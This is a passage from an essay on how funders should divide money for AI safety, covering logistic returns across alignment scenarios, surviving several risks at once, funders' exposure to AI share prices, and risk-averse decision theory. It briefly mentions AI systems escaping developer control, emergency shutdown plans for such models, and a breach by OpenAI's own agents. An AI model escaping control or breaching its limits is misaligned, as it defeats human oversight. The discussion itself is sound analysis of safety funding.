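Now put the curve together with the three scenarios. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99% if alignment is easy, 50% if it is intermediate and 1% if it is hard. If extra money multiplies the odds only slightly, and with logarithmic returns, each scenario's share should be proportional to its probability times *q*(1 − *q*):

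| | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe (*q*) | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| Probability × *q*(1 − *q*) | 0.0059 | 0.0750 | 0.0010 |
| Share of the money | 7% | 92% | 1% |

The 60:30:10 split has become 7:92:1, so almost all the effort now goes to one future. The remaining case for spreading effort depends on how sure people are of the numbers in the second row.

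This argument also depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody has observed. Suppose instead that each project removes 1% of the remaining risk. It would cut the risk by 0.99 percentage points if catastrophe were 99% likely, and by 0.5 points if it were 50% likely. On that model, effort reduces risk most where catastrophe is most likely. The logistic model seems more plausible if survival requires many things to go right at once, because a single improvement achieves little until most of the others are in place. The proportional model seems to fit better if separate safeguards each catch some of the failures.

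### Playing to your outs

The logistic argument can lead pessimists to the awkward conclusion that they should put most of the money into a scenario they think is unlikely. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard, a 15% chance that it is intermediate and a 5% chance that it is easy, and accepts the other figures in the table. Under the formula, this person should put 82% of the money into the intermediate scenario and only 17% into the hard one.

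Many pessimists reject this advice. They prefer research that would help in the world they think most likely, even if it will probably fail, over research that looks promising only because it assumes an easier world. One reason is that each added assumption makes the scenario less likely. A researcher who relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, is preparing for a future that has a 2.7% chance of occurring. With five such assumptions, the chance is about 0.24%. The formula already accounts for this by multiplying by the probability of each scenario, but people who make hopeful assumptions one at a time often lose track of how many they have made.

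A small change in the estimates can also reverse the formula's result. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the hard scenario is 10% instead of 1%, the pessimist should put about 65% of the money into that scenario.

 

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds one of the gloomiest views. As Ladish summarises it in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, humanity is very likely doomed, and people should try to maximise the log odds of its survival and think of this as "dying with dignity". If *q* is the chance of survival, the log odds are the logarithm of *q*/(1 − *q*). Doubling the odds adds the same amount to the log odds whether the chance of survival starts at 1% or 50%, so people can see that they are making progress even when the chance itself barely changes.

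Log odds suit that purpose, but they can mislead a funder who is choosing between scenarios. A funder who averaged the log odds across the easy, intermediate and hard scenarios would return to the 60:30:10 split, because doubling the odds of survival adds the same amount to the average whether survival is very unlikely or could go either way. To avoid this, funders have to calculate the overall chance of survival before taking its log odds.

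Ladish accepts the aim but finds the talk of dying demotivating, and borrows an analogy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. The player does better to work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and to play as though one will turn up. For AI safety, that could mean spending most of one's time looking for outs, such as new alignment strategies, exceptionally talented researchers or policies that would buy time.

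The image could lead people to bet everything on one unlikely scheme, which Ladish warns against. He distinguishes comfortable but improbable assumptions from things that have to work if humanity is to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. The distinction is useful, but people who badly want their project to matter will find it easy to believe it is one of the necessary ones.

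Some funders concentrate on the future they fear most. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* puts the existential risk from a range of other problems in the low tens of per cent, but calls catastrophe nearly certain if someone builds a ruthless, unaligned superintelligence while alignment theory is anywhere near its current level. The strategy is therefore to fund only work that might delay or prevent such a system, including technical research ambitious enough that it might still apply to AI far beyond human ability. One grantmaker can reasonably specialise like this while others cover easier scenarios. If the whole field did the same, it would rely on a single view of how hard alignment is.

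People can be too optimistic or too pessimistic about which futures are winnable. Those who enjoy theory may conclude too quickly that only a brilliant new idea can help, while those who enjoy engineering may conclude too quickly that existing methods will do. Training might also, by luck, produce AI systems that do roughly what people intend, and ordinary work on monitoring, security and standards could then make the difference. Because the logistic formula is very sensitive to estimates nobody can check, a funder has good reason to fund some work aimed at scenarios that look nearly safe or nearly hopeless.

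### When humanity has to survive every risk

Only one of the easy, intermediate and hard scenarios can come true. But humanity may face several dangers in the same future, such as an engineered pandemic and an AI system that escapes control, and it has to survive all of them. If the dangers are independent, the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out how to divide a budget in that situation. They assume that each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a fixed amount. For each risk, they divide the current chance of survival by the gain per dollar. The result, which they call "complacency", is the amount of money that would double the chance of survival. The lower a risk's complacency, the more money it should get.

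They give an example in which the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it lifts the overall chance from 1.6% to 3.6% rather than to 3.2%. Suppose that either improvement would cost the whole $100 million budget. The complacencies are then $80 million and $100 million, and the best plan is to spend $60 million on the deadlier risk and $40 million on the other, for an overall chance of 3.92%. Splitting the money beats spending it all on either risk, even though returns against each risk are constant, because progress on one makes progress on the other more valuable.

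When the possible futures are alternatives, the logistic curve implies that effort is worth most at even odds. But when humanity has to survive every danger, effort is worth most against the greatest one. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one danger and a 50% chance of surviving another, so its overall chance is 5%. Doubling the odds of surviving the first raises the overall chance to 9.1%, while doubling the odds of surviving the second raises it only to 6.7%.

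Elga and colleagues then tested whether people divide money this way. They asked participants in the United States to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with $100 million to divide among efforts to prevent three independent disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. Each person did six of the task's 120 versions. In the first experiment, 783 of the 1,199 people recruited finished and passed an attention check.

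Participants rightly gave more money to risks that money could do more to reduce, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple model of their choices, the chance of survival had about a quarter of the weight needed to match the best allocations. Participants also spread the money too evenly. On a measure from 0 (everything on one risk) to 1.10 (an equal three-way split), their allocations averaged 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best ones.

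The measure of evenness may overstate the mistake because it appears to be based on the average allocation for each task, across about 39 people, and averages look more even than individual choices. If half the participants put everything on one risk and half put everything on another, the average would be an equal split.

A second experiment, with a final sample of 1,289 people, described the same tasks in terms of the chance of avoiding each disaster. One group also saw how many times larger that chance would become if the whole budget went to preventing that disaster. This figure gave them most of what they needed to find the best answer. Neither version improved the allocations. Of the people who saw the extra figure, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other group.

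The participants were members of the public, and professional grantmakers might do better. Returns against each risk were also constant in the experiments. Real returns probably diminish, which would make a more even split less of a mistake.

The dangers in the study were extreme too. In one task, the disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, leaving less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga (2025) agreed with a commenter that the effect is modest when every risk is below about 10%. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, raising the lower chance slightly is worth only 10% more than raising the higher one by the same amount. For such risks, funders can add up the reductions and, unless returns diminish, give everything to the project that offers the largest reduction per dollar.

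For anyone who thinks the dangers are much greater than that, Elga and colleagues suggest comparing complete ways of dividing the budget, each with an estimate of the overall risk that would remain. Funders usually compare projects one at a time, which hides how the projects interact.

### When every funder holds AI shares

A varied set of projects is less secure if all the money for them comes from one source. Coefficient Giving still relies mainly on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. They therefore won't profit personally from the shares, but if the nonprofit still holds them, the amount it can give away depends on their price.

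The new money is even more exposed to AI companies' valuations. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. His projection, made in September 2026, depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since done so, at a valuation Pollard puts at $1.5 trillion. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, which helped investigate a breach by OpenAI's own agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

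In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, a co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. If five funders each had an independent 10% chance of such a loss, the chance of all five suffering it would be 1 in 100,000, but if they all depend on the same few companies, it could be close to 10%.

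The field has already had one shared shock, the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruist causes. The movement was still recovering when Dina (2026) wrote *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*.

Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth far less after one. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, the danger might shrink too. Under logarithmic returns, if spending on safety fell by 80%, an extra dollar would do five times as much good as before, provided that the work still mattered as much. The commenter's reply therefore holds only if such a crash makes safety work at most a fifth as important.

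The effect of a crash depends on its cause. Chen agreed that a crash would probably slow progress towards AI that improves itself, but pointed out that a government might instead shut down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Cheap rival models could also destroy the leading companies' profits. In either case, the field would lose much of its money while AI remained just as dangerous.

Spending need not fall as much as wealth does. If the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion shrank by 80%, it would still have about $33 billion, more than sixteen times what all AI safety funders together will spend in 2026. The organisations most at risk are those that have hired staff expecting gifts from people, including many Anthropic employees, who can't yet sell their shares. Funders with cash can protect these organisations by paying for several years of work in advance.

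## Whether the risk that counts is the funder's or the world's

Diminishing returns can justify spreading money even for a funder who is indifferent to risk. But many donors spread it because they hate the thought of achieving nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, describe a donor called Mustafa who has $1,000 to give and is considering two health charities. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, and he expects slightly more from the first. If the two chances are independent, splitting the money cuts his risk of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%, but it also slightly lowers the good he should expect to do.

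Splitting lowers the risk that Mustafa's own contribution fails, but it does very little to lower the world's risk. Thousands of other people give to both charities, so how he divides $1,000 hardly affects how much the world could gain or lose.

Rethink Priorities modelled difference-making risk aversion, which is the fear of wasting one's own grant, separately from risk aversion about the world, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes whoever causes them. A funder with the first kind will look for a project that rarely fails, while a funder with the second will look for the project that makes a catastrophe least likely, even if that project usually fails.

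### Putting a number on caution

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of rational choice that allows for either kind of caution. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but it seems reasonable for Sheila to choose the first.

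Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, permits that choice. Start with the worst possible result, *x*₁, which you are sure to equal or beat. Then add each step up to a better result, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that far:

value = *x*₁ + *r*(*p*₂) × (*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *r*(*p*₃) × (*x*₃ − *x*₂) + …

Here *p*₂ is the chance of getting at least *x*₂, and so on. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², unlikely improvements get much less weight than their probability. Sheila's even chance of 100 species is then worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, so she takes the 49.

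Now apply *r*(*p*) = *p*² to the three invented grants, counting only the change each one makes to the risk of catastrophe, in basis points:

- Steady grant: 0.90² × 1 = 0.81
- Long shot: 0.02² × 100 = 0.04
- Two-sided grant: −20 + (0.95² × 20) + (0.10² × 40) = −1.55

The grants' expected values were 0.9, 2 and 3, so this donor ranks them in the opposite order and would rather do nothing than make the two-sided grant. A much less cautious donor would still prefer the steady grant to the long shot. With functions of the form *p*ᵏ, the steady grant ranks higher once *k* passes about 1.21. Someone who would swap Sheila's even chance of 100 species for a guaranteed 43 is cautious enough to prefer the steady grant.

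The ranking also depends on what the donor counts as making a difference. If only preventing a catastrophe counts, the long shot is more than twice as likely to succeed as the steady grant, so it scores about five times as high under the same *p*² weighting. The two-sided grant still scores below zero because it could cause a catastrophe. The steady grant is therefore the cautious choice only for a donor who dislikes failure and counts a one-basis-point cut in risk as a success.

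### Judging the grants by the state of the world

Suppose instead that the donor cares only about whether a catastrophe happens, and that its probability is 20% without any of the grants. The long shot has a 98% chance of leaving humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe at 80% and a 2% chance of raising it to 81%, which gives an overall chance of 80.02%. The other two grants also each reduce to a single probability of avoiding catastrophe.

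| | Steady grant | Long shot | Two-sided grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cut in risk (basis points) | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Score for the difference made, with *p*² | 0.81 | 0.04 | −1.55 |
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 80.009% | 80.02% | 80.03% |
| Gain in the world's score, with *p*² (basis points) | 1.44 | 3.20 | 4.80 |

In the last row, a world with a catastrophe scores 0 and a world without one scores 1. An 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe is then worth 0.64, and the row shows how much each grant adds to that. The donor is as risk-averse as before, but the grants now rank in the same order as they do by expected value.

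When there are only two possible outcomes, an option stochastically dominates another if it gives a higher chance of the better outcome. Anyone who respects stochastic dominance must therefore rank the two-sided grant first, the long shot second and the steady grant last, whatever their attitude to risk, so the ranking doesn't depend on using *p*².

The two-sided grant ranks first even after counting its 5% chance of raising the risk, which lowers its figure from 80.04% to 80.03%. Someone might still refuse the grant because they think causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. That is a moral objection to doing harm, not an attitude to risk, and it gives no reason to prefer the steady grant to the long shot.

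### What the result depends on

The result holds only if the grants affect nothing except the probability of catastrophe. Real grants often have other benefits. Better safety tests might also prevent some ordinary fraud, which would be valuable whether or not a catastrophe happened. Suppose this benefit is certain and worth as much as cutting the risk by 1.5 basis points. The steady grant's expected value then rises to 2.4, above the long shot's 2. Neither grant now dominates the other, and attitudes to risk can change the ranking.

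In this case, though, risk aversion about the world favours the long shot. With *p*², the steady grant scores 1.44 + 1.5 = 2.94 and the long shot still scores 3.20. When humanity's chance of survival is near 80%, this donor gives each small cut in the risk 1.6 times its ordinary weight, while the certain benefit keeps a weight of 1. If that chance were below 50%, the donor would give cuts in the risk less than their ordinary weight and lean towards the certain benefit. A very cautious person who is very pessimistic about AI may therefore have a reason to prefer work with reliable side benefits.

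The donor also has to know the probabilities, or be willing to treat a best guess like a known probability. Ambiguity aversion can change the ranking even when the donor considers only the risk to the world, and it can favour either the steady grant or the long shot, depending on which futures the donor fears.

The two outcomes also have to be the only ones that matter. A near-miss that kills millions is different from extinction. If humanity survives, some futures would be much better than others, and some might be worse than extinction.

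### Could caution favour extinction?

Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future for humanity. Pettigrew argues that a longtermist who is even moderately averse to risk should prefer hastening extinction to preventing it. He models four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Probability | Value |
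|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Middling | about 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

The two long futures each last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time. In the miserable one, most people live in constant suffering, perhaps as slaves of a small ruling group. A donation cuts the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes each of the other futures more likely in proportion. Since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the donation does a great deal of good in expectation, about a billion units.

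With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the happy future's 1-in-100,000 chance counts as only 1 in 10 billion, because the happy future is the best outcome. The miserable future's chance of 1 in 10 million counts as about 1 in 5 million, because it is the worst. The miserable future therefore has about 2,000 times the weight of the happy one, so anything that makes both more likely looks very bad. Pettigrew gets the same ranking for every function *p*ᵏ with *k* above 1.5. With *k* at 1.5, Sheila would value her even chance of 100 species at about 35, which is not extreme risk aversion.

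Pettigrew argues that even a donor who is indifferent to risk may need to be cautious when choosing for others. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers deciding whether to continue towards a summit in worsening weather. All eight value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three are too risk-averse to continue. He thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that people who choose on behalf of others should give extra weight to the attitudes of the most cautious. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so on this view everyone should be cautious when choosing on behalf of future generations.

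Pettigrew shows that the conclusion holds under large changes in the probability of extinction and in the size of the donation's effect. But it depends on the happy future being extremely unlikely. If that future is still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, and the risk function is still *p*², preventing extinction becomes the better choice again once the chance of the happy future is above about 1%. At 10%, the happy future's gain outweighs the miserable future's by about ten to one. Many longtermists would put the chance of a very good future well above 1%.

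Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a person who fears a miserable future should work against it directly, for example by trying to prevent permanent totalitarian rule. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making good or middling futures more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. They also think attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve war or other violence, and so might make a miserable future more likely. These points seem decisive against acting on Pettigrew's conclusion, but they don't show that ordinary work to prevent extinction is good by risk-averse standards.

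Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also reject the lesson of the climbers. They think the leader may have to turn back because the others haven't consented to a serious danger, not because the others' attitudes to risk deserve extra weight. A rule that favoured the cautious would seem to make it wrong to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without first checking that they like gambling. Pettigrew avoids this implication by limiting his rule to cases of possible harm, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it is simpler to appeal to the harm itself.

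Respecting the risk attitudes of future people is even harder, because our choices affect who they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born now would face an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child born ten years later would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. If the parent follows the attitude of the child who will actually exist, either choice is wrong once made, because the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours not waiting. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* raises the related objection that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their risk attitudes when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it isn't.

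Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people shouldn't be risk-averse at all when choosing for others. On this view, Sheila may be cautious with her own birdwatching, but a donor should choose whatever gives other people the highest expected welfare. Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction, and in a later version of his paper he presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism.

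Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support choosing the steady grant. Suppose all three grants make extinction less likely and make the other futures more likely in the proportions Pettigrew assumes. The steady grant would then do less damage than the long shot because it reduces the chance of extinction by less, but keeping the money would be better than either. An AI catastrophe also need not mean extinction. If AI let a small group hold power forever, the catastrophe might itself be the long miserable future, and a donor who feared the worst would have even more reason to prevent it.

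### Choosing a worse gamble

Risk aversion about the world gives the steady grant little support, so most of the case for it has to rest on the donor's concern with the difference they make themselves. Greaves and colleagues argue that caution about one's own difference conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean preferring whatever is better for the world. In a case they call "Swap and sweeten", a fair coin decides how many people survive if you do nothing, and you can choose one of two ways to help. The table gives the total number of survivors, using invented figures that match the structure of their case.

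| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A saves ten people whether a coin lands heads or tails. Option B saves nobody on heads and 21 people on tails. A donor who looks only at the difference they make, and who weights probabilities by *p*², scores A at 10 and B at 0.5² × 21 = 5.25, so they choose A.

For everyone else, B is better. If B led to 20 survivors on tails instead of 21, it would be the same gamble as A with heads and tails swapped. Both options guarantee at least 10 survivors and give a 50% chance of at least 20, but only B gives any chance of 21, so B stochastically dominates A. The cautious donor still chooses A until B saves 40 people on tails.

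Some AI safety work does all its good when things would otherwise go badly. Emergency plans for shutting down a model that has escaped its developer's control are an example. Most of the time, nobody will need the plans, so a funder who wants a visible achievement will find them unattractive. A funder who cares about the world should value them because they help in the cases where help matters most.

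The same problem affects the three grants when catastrophe and survival are the only outcomes. The long shot stochastically dominates the steady grant, but the donor who looks at the difference their own grant makes chooses the steady grant.

A cautious donor could reply that A isn't always worse, since choosing it leaves ten more people alive if the coin lands heads. A is the worse gamble, but it wasn't certain to turn out worse. This defence fails when several donors reason the same way.

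### When cautious donors act together

Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project always saves two lives but does a little harm, say equivalent to losing half a life. Each risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work, but nobody knows which.

| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
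|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

For each donor, Safe does 1.5 lives' worth of good for certain. Risky has an expected value of 2 but scores only 1 under the *p*² weighting. Both donors therefore choose Safe, and together they do 3 lives' worth of good. If both had chosen Risky, they would have saved four people for certain, so the risk each donor avoided was a personal one that didn't exist for the people they were trying to help.

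Funders of AI safety could be in a similar position if two research programmes relied on opposite assumptions about how AI systems will develop. Each programme might be a long shot for its own funder, even though one of the assumptions had to be right. Real programmes rarely complement each other this well, since both can fail. But the risk to each funder can still differ from the risk to the world when neither programme is certain to succeed.

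Suppose fifty funders each choose between a steady grant and a long shot, and all the projects are independent. If each funder applies the risk weighting *p*² to its own grant, the steady grant scores 0.81 basis points and the long shot 0.04, so all fifty choose steady grants. If they apply the same weighting to their combined results, fifty steady grants score about 44 basis points and fifty long shots about 48, so these very cautious funders should all choose long shots.

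The same calculation applies to one foundation that makes fifty grants. If it applies its caution to each grant separately, it will build a portfolio that it would reject as a whole. A foundation that cares about its own record therefore still has to decide whether that record covers a grant, a year or its entire existence. Greaves and colleagues point out that Rio and Renzo could avoid their mistake by caring about what they achieve together. But if Rio can care about Renzo's results, it is hard to see why he shouldn't care about everyone else's too, which would mean caring about the results for the world as a whole.

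Well-meaning people can also produce bad results together even if none of them cares how much difference they personally make. For example, two friends may fail to meet because each guesses wrongly where the other will be. Greaves and colleagues argue that false beliefs or poor communication are to blame in such cases. Rio and Renzo's bad result comes only from their preferences, since they have no false beliefs and each would still prefer Safe after hearing the other's plan.

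Greaves and colleagues consider one case that is harder to explain away. Two people who care only about the world, one risk-averse and the other indifferent to risk, can each have good reason to make a choice that leaves both certainly worse off by their own standards. So risk aversion about the world can cause the same kind of failure when people have different amounts of it. Greaves and colleagues suggest either that benevolence requires one particular attitude to risk, or that this is a failure to coordinate attitudes. The second answer seems a little convenient, because people can't simply agree to share an attitude to risk. Still, a group can avoid the problem if its members share the same beliefs and the same attitude to the world's risk, as Rio and Renzo do.

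### What would have happened otherwise

To measure the difference they make, a donor needs to decide what would have happened otherwise. *Better difference-making views* objects to the obvious baseline, in which the donor does nothing, because someone who cares about consequences has no reason to treat inaction as special. If the donor uses their current plans as the baseline instead, they will tend to keep those plans, whatever they are.

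With the three grants, this effect is strong enough that a foundation with the *p*² attitude chooses differently depending only on its previous plan. Suppose it already plans to make the steady grant. Switching to the long shot will probably lose it one basis point and has only a small chance of gaining about 100, so the switch scores −0.95 and the foundation stays with the steady grant. If it already plans to fund the long shot, switching to the steady grant will probably gain one basis point but has a 2% chance of giving up a success worth 100. That switch scores −3.15, so the foundation stays with the long shot.

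*Better difference-making views* suggests several repairs, one of which is to sort each option's possible results from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 or 10 survivors, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 21. In that order, A adds 10 and 10, while B adds 10 and 11, so the donor correctly chooses B. But this repair also removes the defence of safe bets. When the only outcomes are catastrophe and survival, the sorted comparison ranks the three grants by how much they raise the chance of survival, and the steady grant comes last again.

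The repair has a drawback for people who find difference-making attractive. On heads, A saves ten real people who would die under B, and sorting leaves this out. A donor who thinks of a difference as what actually happens because of a choice may therefore reject the repair and accept that they will sometimes choose a dominated gamble.

Funders also have a practical reason to look only at the difference they make, since they know much more about their grants than about the total amount of good in the world. This shortcut doesn't change which option is best for a funder who wants the highest expected value, because what happens anyway adds the same amount to every option's expected value. But it can mislead a risk-averse funder. As in the coin example, their best choice can depend on how badly things would go without any help, which the shortcut leaves out.

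### Who can claim to care about their own difference

The most natural defence of difference-making is that people want their lives to mean something. A researcher who spends forty years on projects that all fail will find little comfort in knowing they were good bets. Nobody has to be purely benevolent, and someone who gives up a better-paid career to work on AI safety can reasonably want to see some result.

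Greaves and colleagues accept that this desire is understandable, but show that it can conflict badly with helping people. In their example, a man called Jon hears of a landslide. If it is mild, he can save two people and one will still die. If it is severe, he can save six and 14 will still die. If Jon wanted above all to make a large difference, he would hope for the severe landslide. But if he had a treatable disease himself, he would never wish for a worse one just so that the treatment could save him more years of life.

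Jon's wish can't do any damage because he has no control over the landslide, but choosing the steady grant over the long shot can do damage. Greaves and colleagues add that people who want meaning usually want it from doing good, and that it seems incoherent to seek it by doing less good than one could. This is persuasive for someone whose main aim is to help. It is weaker against a researcher who openly wants both to help and to look back on a success, and who is willing to give up some expected impact for a better chance of the second.

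The researcher's claim is strongest when two projects have nearly the same expected value, because others then lose very little if the researcher chooses the one more likely to succeed. With the invented grants, choosing the safer one means giving up more than half of the expected cut in the risk of catastrophe. Practical reasons for choosing safer work, such as needing a publication to keep a job, don't depend on this claim, because they already belong in the estimate of expected value.

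A foundation can justify safe bets by appealing to accountability, even though it has no life of its own to make meaningful and can make enough grants that a single failure matters little. People who give through a fund can't check most of its decisions, and regular successes are some evidence that its staff are competent. If a fund promised its donors reliable results, it should try to deliver them, even if its staff would prefer to take more risk.

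But donors need to know how much risk reduction they give up for that reliability. A fund could tell them that its safe grants would cut the risk by an average of 0.9 basis points and its long shots by an average of 2, and ask which they prefer. If they choose the long shots, the fund can still be accountable by publishing its forecasts and its failures. Coefficient Giving openly says it expects some of its grants to achieve nothing, so it can hardly cite its donors' need for reliable success as a reason to avoid long shots.

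A grantmaker whose promotion depends on visible successes has a personal reason to prefer safe bets. That reason is as understandable in a grantmaker as in a researcher, but the grantmaker is spending money that others gave to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A foundation can reduce this conflict by judging its staff on the quality of their decisions across many grants, including the ones that failed.

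## Whether large successes can be picked in advance

Judging grantmakers on the quality of their decisions makes sense only if some of them choose better than others. Hits-based giving assumes that a few projects do most of the good, and that funders can tell the better long shots from the worse ones in advance. The first assumption can be true without the second, as in a lottery where a few tickets win most of the money but every ticket has the same chance of winning.

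Science is a good place to test both assumptions. Governments and foundations have made a huge number of research grants, and citations give a rough measure of how much other researchers used the results.

### Scientists with room to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit, funds biologists and lets them choose what to work on. It usually appoints them for five years and renews them at least once. When it drops someone, it keeps funding them for another two years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, typically funds a specific project for three to five years and is less forgiving of failure.

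*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed other grants, especially from the NIH. The institute picks people who are already doing very well, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefit of its funding. The economists therefore gave more weight to prize winners who had resembled the Hughes scientists before the appointments, for instance in their number of highly cited papers. They also measured how much each scientist's output changed after the appointment, and left out 49 people who had no good match.

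| Type of paper | Estimated effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Most-cited 5% in the field | +55% |
| Most-cited 1% in the field | +97% |
| Cited less than the scientist's worst earlier paper | +35% |

The Hughes scientists had more big successes and also more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. The estimate for flops is weaker because it doesn't use the before-and-after comparison. The two groups did equally well for about three years after the appointments and diverged only in the fourth or fifth year, so a funder that checked results after three years would have concluded that patient funding made no difference.

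The study is good evidence that tolerating failure can be worthwhile, but Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge its limits. The institute's judges may have spotted people who were about to try something new anyway. Hughes scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than those on NIH grants. The institute considers only exceptional scientists, who have usually made an important discovery independently of their mentors.

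It also picks people and lets them choose their projects. An AI safety funder could copy this by giving proven researchers five years of freedom, but the study provides little evidence about untested founders. It also provides no evidence about projects that backfire, because it measures success by citations, which can't fall below zero.

### What grant reviewers can predict

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for that work. The story shows that expert reviewers can reject a project that turns out to be a major success. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people rarely retell the cases in which reviewers were right to reject a project.

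Clancy's *What does peer review know?* discusses several studies in which reviewers' scores predicted later impact. One, by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, covers more than 130,000 NIH grants made between 1980 and 2008. Impact was very unequal, with the median grant leading to 116 citations and the average grant to 291. Li and Agha compared grants from the same field and year and adjusted for each applicant's record. They found that a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. The scores were most informative among the very best proposals, which is where a hits-based funder would want them to be.

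Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They considered only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that range, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these projects, a project that ended up in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if the NIH had chosen at random. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers should identify the best fifth of proposals and that the NIH could then choose among those by lottery.

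The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. When results vary as much as citations do, grants with better scores can do better on average even if the scores explain almost none of the variation. In the re-analysis, each percentile point of improvement in score went with 9.6 more citations, so a ten-point difference went with 96, in a group whose median was about 128. Part of that gap is probably spurious, because newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha's 15% is the safer figure, since they compared grants from the same year. An extra 15% matters to an agency that makes thousands of grants, though it would be too small to notice in a single grant.

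Neither analysis included rejected proposals, so neither can rule out that reviewers turn away some of the best ideas. Reviewers in medicine also have decades of results to learn from, which AI safety funders lack.

### A list of hits

Coefficient Giving gives three main examples of its successes. In 2017 it began funding David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which wanted to design proteins with then-unproven machine learning methods. Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Coefficient Giving was also the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for looser limits on building homes and has since won large reforms in California and New York City. Finally, it funded campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. It credits these campaigns with improving the lives of over 250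 million birds a year.

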